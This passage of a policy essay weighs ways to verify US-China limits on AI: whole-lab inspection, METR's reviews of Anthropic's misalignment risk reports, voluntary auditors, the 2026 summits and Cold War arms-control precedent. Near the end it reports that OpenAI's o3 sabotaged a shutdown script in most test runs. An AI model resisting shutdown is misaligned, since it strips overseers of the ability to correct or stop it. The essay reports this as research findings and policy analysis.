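Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, would accept this exposure. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they say they think governments need not wait years for monitoring devices that protect secrets. They propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. Inspectors could have AI agents search this material for possible violations.

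Inspectors with this access could check rules that can't be verified by counting chips. To enforce a ban on AI doing AI research on its own, they would examine the jobs using the most compute, limit how long AI agents work alone, and make sure no agent could start a training run. To enforce limits on post-training (the later stages of training, which teach a model particular skills), they would test the model before and after. They could also read the training tasks to see whether they taught permitted skills, such as medicine, or forbidden ones.

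This would meet Coe and Vaynman's demand for transparency, at least inside the inspected companies. As for the demand for security, Choussat and Khoja argue that inspection would not change much, because rival states can get the secrets anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards. A foreign government can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or hide spyware in hardware.

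The argument is strongest for general ideas, which spread quickly, and weaker for details. A spy gets fragments, often late, and has to work out which matter, whereas an inspector could search everything and ask the engineers to explain it. In Gan's model, copying provides most of the follower's early progress, so faster copying would shorten the time a cheat needs to catch up. Companies also behave as if they still have secrets worth protecting, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's report on its research.

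The American government would probably object that it would give away more than it received, because American models lead. China would learn more from the exchange, but it would have to show its largest laboratories' chips, including any smuggled ones, to the government that enforces the export controls. Both governments would worry about sabotage. Choussat and Khoja suggest that a country could respond to a refusal by poisoning the other's training data or attacking its chips. An inspector who knew the network and the staff would be well placed to help plan such an attack, which is similar to what Iraq feared.

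A company would add that its files contain customers' data and perhaps military work. It might also doubt that inspectors would find much at a dishonest competitor. Employees could discuss forbidden work outside the monitored systems, and a government could move the project to an organisation not on the list. Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden projects by auditing chip manufacturers' sales and checking satellite images and electricity use, so their proposal still depends on a good chip register.

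American and Russian inspectors entered each other's bases and counted warheads by hand, but the warheads were under covers and the inspectors had no access to the designers' messages. This precedent better supports a narrower form of AI inspection, in which inspectors interview staff and read job records while privacy tools now under development keep the code and weights hidden. Narrower inspections would catch less, but a government might agree to them sooner.

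Full access becomes more plausible if both governments are frightened enough to care less about their secrets. Choussat and Khoja think a political shock at home could quickly produce this change. Vaynman's later research offers some support, as she finds that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible (New Books Network, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, 2026).

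### METR inside the laboratories

METR already does a limited form of whole-lab inspection at American companies that invite it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. So competitors will trust the same outsider, at least when they are firms in one country.

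METR's October 2026 review shows what an outsider can learn from documents alone. Anthropic had published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that the developer did not intend). Three METR reviewers read the fuller internal version for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

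Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written about itself, like nuclear inspectors who read a state's declaration closely but do not visit the plant. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it did neither.

The terms changed while METR was preparing the review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In METR's November reviews, Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. One of those reviews, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in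 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk was low. It added that models from July might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but that rule does not cover friendships.

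METR has been willing to criticise its host. As early as May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. METR can publish its doubts, but it cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run, and Anthropic could end METR's access without violating any treaty.

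Even an auditor with full authority would need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standard safety claims that outsiders could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A limit on chips or training would be easier to audit than a general safety claim, because inspectors could compare it with records.

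### The auditors due by the end of December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is also to form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that date. These commitments are all voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

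The arrangement could still train inspectors for AI companies and produce records that a later treaty could use. It gives a foreign government little assurance for now, because each company hires its own auditor. A Chinese official has no more reason to trust an auditor hired by OpenAI than an American official would have to trust one hired by Huawei. They might trust an auditor that both governments chose and could question, but the companies' commitments do not provide for one.

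## Would the United States and China accept verified limits?

Even an auditor that the United States and China both trusted would have no rule to check, because the two governments have not agreed on one. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and a fourth meeting is due in mid-December. They agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither commitment limits AI development or provides for verification.

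### Three summits in 2026

The first meeting took place in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal outcome, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opened with a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". A new trade board seemed to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

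The two sides made further progress in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry said this round of trade talks included the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards the two governments published nearly identical texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council expected it "in November 2026".

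Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left open what counts as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a blog post republished by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives a possible example of an incident. It retells a CNN report that a chatbot used by American military analysts wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government had publicly linked the case to the new channel.

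Before the third meeting, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention military AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

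Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second version would let armies automate much of what they do. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Either version would be very hard to verify, because a software change can determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval. The nearest precedent is a statement from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

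It is unclear whether the AI exchange planned for November took place. Neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Abiri's article in the Chinese magazine Caixin still carried a note that the next round was due that month.

### Why Lonergan calls this confidence-building

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. Such measures are meant to reduce tension and the risk that an accident escalates. She argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they have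 no means of verification or enforcement.

The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It gave the two leaders a quick way to explain themselves, though it removed no missiles. The AI channel could do the same. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese electricity network, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it.

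A warning channel does little to reassure a government that fears a secret training run. It might still make later agreements easier, because officials would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident and learn whom to call.

### The case against any limit

In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg argued that the United States should not seek limits at all. They called it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, noting that a single model might do legal work, write scam emails and help design proteins on the same day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". In their view, inspectors cannot enforce a ceiling on the chip-hours, model weights, engineers or electricity that countries compete over.

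Dodge and Hochberg are right about how people use a model, since no inventory will show what an army asks a permitted model to do. But most proposed limits apply to building new models, which takes thousands of chips that inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want governments to control chips, including those "already in the wild", which requires tracking them. Nuclear technology also has civil and military uses, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

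The nuclear comparison is limited, however, because inspectors can detect a plant's switch to weapon-grade uranium by sampling the material, whereas forbidden training in a data centre leaves nothing to sample. To detect that training, they would need either monitoring devices that are not ready or far more access than any government has offered.

Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that states would give up something so valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its unreleased models had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Five months earlier, it had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80–90% of a spying campaign against about 30 targets.

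The United States and the Soviet Union valued their missiles but still agreed to cap them. A limit on future AI models would let the United States and China keep the ones they have. But missiles can still deter an attack after both sides stop building them, whereas a country that stops improving its AI may become more vulnerable to cyberattack, since criminals and other states will keep finding new ways in. An agreement might therefore need to exempt work on cyber defence, which inspectors would struggle to distinguish from work on cyberattack.

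#### Would only China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg's most serious charge is that China would sign in order to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They cite China's conduct under trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of earlier arms treaties. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

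Verification is meant for rivals that do not trust each other. China's record under trade agreements is weak evidence of whether it would comply with a treaty that has inspectors. Such a treaty would not depend on Chinese courts, and trade agreements have nothing like the inspections at Votkinsk, the Soviet missile plant that American inspectors monitored under the INF Treaty. If China were determined to build a forbidden model, it could also do so without a treaty, openly and with all its chips. The added danger under a treaty is that the United States would have slowed down in the meantime.

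That loss could be large if inspectors took a year to discover the project. Dodge and Hochberg are therefore largely right about a strict cap on training, given the tools available in December 2026. They are less right about a rule that covers only very large data centres, because satellites can already find those.

Chinese officials have reason to doubt Washington as well. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A new president could abandon an AI agreement just as easily.

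Dodge and Hochberg also warn that agreements can spread the technology they are meant to control. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, countries received nuclear technology and training for civil use, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. The warning applies to Plan A, which would publish nearly all AI research, and to whole-lab inspection, but not to counting chips, which would teach inspectors very little about how to build a model.

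#### Is it better to deny China the chips?

Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want strict allied controls on chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services and software, while the United States develops AI as fast as it can. The great advantage of this approach is that Washington can act without Beijing's consent. The Commerce Department tightened its rules again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including those on chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China is "probably many years behind" with its own chips.

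The policy slows only one of the two countries. If the main danger is that developers lose control of a very capable model, a model built in a hurry in California is no safer than one built in Beijing. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite evidence of this danger. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. Dodge and Hochberg call these scenarios contrived, but conclude that models may be starting to defend themselves.

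This reply won't persuade someone who thinks American companies will solve the problem in time, or that Chinese dominance would be worse than a somewhat higher risk of disaster. That disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is and what each side would do with a lead, so better inspection cannot settle it.

### What Chinese officials and commentators want

China has proposed international rules of its own. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI and suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg interpret this as an attempt to write the rules and slow the United States down. But China also acts on concerns about AI at home, where it requires developers to register and test many models. Its national safety framework lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. Some of its motives differ from American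 ones. Its first rules were meant to protect controls on information, and Lonergan notes that China also considers AI a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule.

The most detailed Chinese agenda for the November exchange came from a state-media account, in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It suggests three tasks:

- The two countries would agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control.
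- They would decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to do so.
- They would bring more countries into the discussion.

The second task would go further than the September announcement, which sets no penalty for silence. Huxiu's account suggests that the first task is difficult because China wants equal treatment and does not want Washington alone to define a serious threat to national security. Both countries may want a rule on runaway models but disagree about whether it covers a particular cyberattack.

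Commentary in the Chinese press rejects the idea that one country must lose for the other to gain. China Economic Net called for shared risk assessment and global rules, and argued that technology barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone. Scholars at Fudan University consider the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. None of these texts proposes capping AI training or letting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

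#### Would a limit freeze the American lead?

China's nuclear history suggests one reason for its caution. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China called the treaty a fraud that protected the monopoly of countries that already had the bomb, and it tested its first bomb the following year. It did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. More recently, it refused to join American and Russian talks on nuclear limits because its arsenal was much smaller than theirs.

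Whether an AI agreement would freeze the American lead depends on what it limits. If the United States had 10 million AI chips and China had 2 million, a freeze on chips would preserve that five-to-one advantage. A common ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run would let China catch up to American developers in the size of their training runs, because either country could reach the ceiling in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. The United States would still be able to run five times as many copies of its models.

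The first design confirms the Chinese fear, and the second confirms the fear of Dodge and Hochberg. A compromise might set a common ceiling and slowly raise China's permitted share of chips, but each side would have to accept part of what it fears. Unequal shares can also cause resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five of America's, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

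#### Inspectors or spies?

China has openly objected to the use of nuclear inspections as a cover for spying. When it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification rights, including through espionage. During the negotiations, it had wanted any on-site inspection to require a two-thirds vote of the executive council. The treaty's requirement of 30 votes out of 51 was a compromise.

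Chinese buyers of AI hardware have already had the same worry, fearing that someone might tamper with Nvidia chips during American tests. The fear is reasonable, since inspectors inside a laboratory would see commercial and perhaps military secrets. But China does accept international inspectors at its declared chemical plants, and it may find an international body with narrow powers easier to accept than American officials with broad ones. Such a body would also fit Yuyuan Tantian's wish to involve more countries, though a large organisation would probably take longer to act on a suspicion.

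### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says binding agreements are probably impossible for now and proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because it considers this necessary for its own security. Officials and experts from both countries would meet to share warnings about new threats and ways of testing for them.

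Each country could learn from the other. American researchers have more experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. China has more experience regulating AI, and Sheehan says its rules have not dramatically slowed innovation.

Sharing safety methods can also make a rival's models more capable. Sheehan would accept that if the gain in safety were much larger than the gain in capability. For example, he thinks the United States would want even an adversary to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. But nobody can measure safety that precisely, and a test for a dangerous ability may show a developer how to create it. Where the risk is too high, he would limit talks to general approaches.

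Sheehan thinks detailed conversation soon shows whether officials have seriously considered a risk, though not whether they will act, and he does not expect either side to take the other's word. Such conversation would be useful to a government that now assumes its rival takes no precautions, but it would not reassure one that suspects a hidden project. Sheehan concedes that his approach may prove insufficient. He also warns against trading safety promises for looser chip controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession will pursue it half-heartedly.

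#### Nobody is in charge

Even these modest talks need officials who understand the models and can commit their governments. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who know how to test frontier AI are not the ones who make policy.

Most of the testing expertise in the United States is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Companies let CAISI examine their models voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month created a voluntary, classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The Treasury leads the talks with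 China, but it has few staff for the task and little experience with AI.

In China, the internet regulator, several economic ministries, the foreign ministry, the security services and the army divide responsibility for AI. None of them has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. American officials who wanted to compare test results might therefore meet diplomats who had never run such a test, and Chinese officials could have the same problem in Washington.

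The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, led mainly by diplomats and White House staff. Those talks did not continue under the next American president. The current AI talks are part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

Asia Society expects one or two years of work before anything durable emerges, and it expects the result to be several linked channels rather than one treaty. It suggests starting with risks from biological, nuclear and similar weapons, because neither country wants other states or terrorists to gain such capabilities. The US Energy Department could contribute, as its nuclear security agency and laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024.

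### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

Soviet leaders also regarded inspection as spying, and they changed their position over three decades.

| Year | Soviet position |
|---|---|
| 1955 | Rejected an American offer to let each side photograph the other's territory from the air |
| 1962–63 | Offered two or three inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, while the United States held out for seven |
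| 1972 | Accepted limits on long-range missiles, checked only by satellites and other national technical means |
| 1976 | Agreed to American observers at some large nuclear explosions for civil engineering, in a treaty that took effect only in 1990 |
| 1986 | Let American scientists place earthquake sensors near its main test site, then accepted foreign inspections of military exercises without a right of refusal |
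| 1987 | Signed the INF Treaty, with inspectors at missile bases and a factory gate |

After talks on a complete nuclear test ban failed in 1962–63, the United States and the Soviet Union banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory and still allowed underground testing. An early AI agreement might similarly cover only data centres large enough for satellites to find.

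The big change came under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. He wanted to cut military spending to revive a stagnant economy, and he feared nuclear war. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 strengthened that fear and discredited official secrecy. He also wanted the United States to remove the missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, and the INF Treaty required it to. In exchange, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, compared with 846 for the United States. Historians disagree about how much the economy, American pressure and Gorbachev's own convictions each contributed.

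Inspection technology explains little of the change, because the inspectors at Votkinsk used methods that already existed in 1963. Dodge and Hochberg cite the strategist Colin Gray for the view that serious arms control between adversaries is politically impossible. This history partly supports him, since agreement had to wait for politics to change. But the Soviet Union was still an adversary with thousands of nuclear warheads in 1987, so the two countries did not have to become friends first.

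The United States was also wary of being inspected. It had demanded the right to inspect suspected sites almost anywhere, but dropped that demand when the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, partly because American intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. AI companies would have at least as much to protect from foreign inspectors.

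The politics of late 2026 have little in common with those of 1987. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Missiles drained the Soviet economy, which gave Gorbachev a financial reason to stop. Neither government has that reason now, because both expect AI to make their economies richer. Asia Society also doubts that a single event, like the first nuclear test in 1945, will make both governments face the danger of AI at once. A disaster caused by a model that escaped human control might do so, but it could also lead each government to blame the other.

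American laboratories' appeals for a slower pace are the closest thing to a change of mind, though they come from companies, not a head of government. The scientists who placed the earthquake sensors in 1986 weren't government officials either. They worked under an arrangement between an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and showed that foreigners could collect useful data near a secret site without learning much else. American and Chinese researchers could similarly test an open-weight model together, which would expose no secret weights. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, and they could add such a test when they meet in Miami in mid-December.
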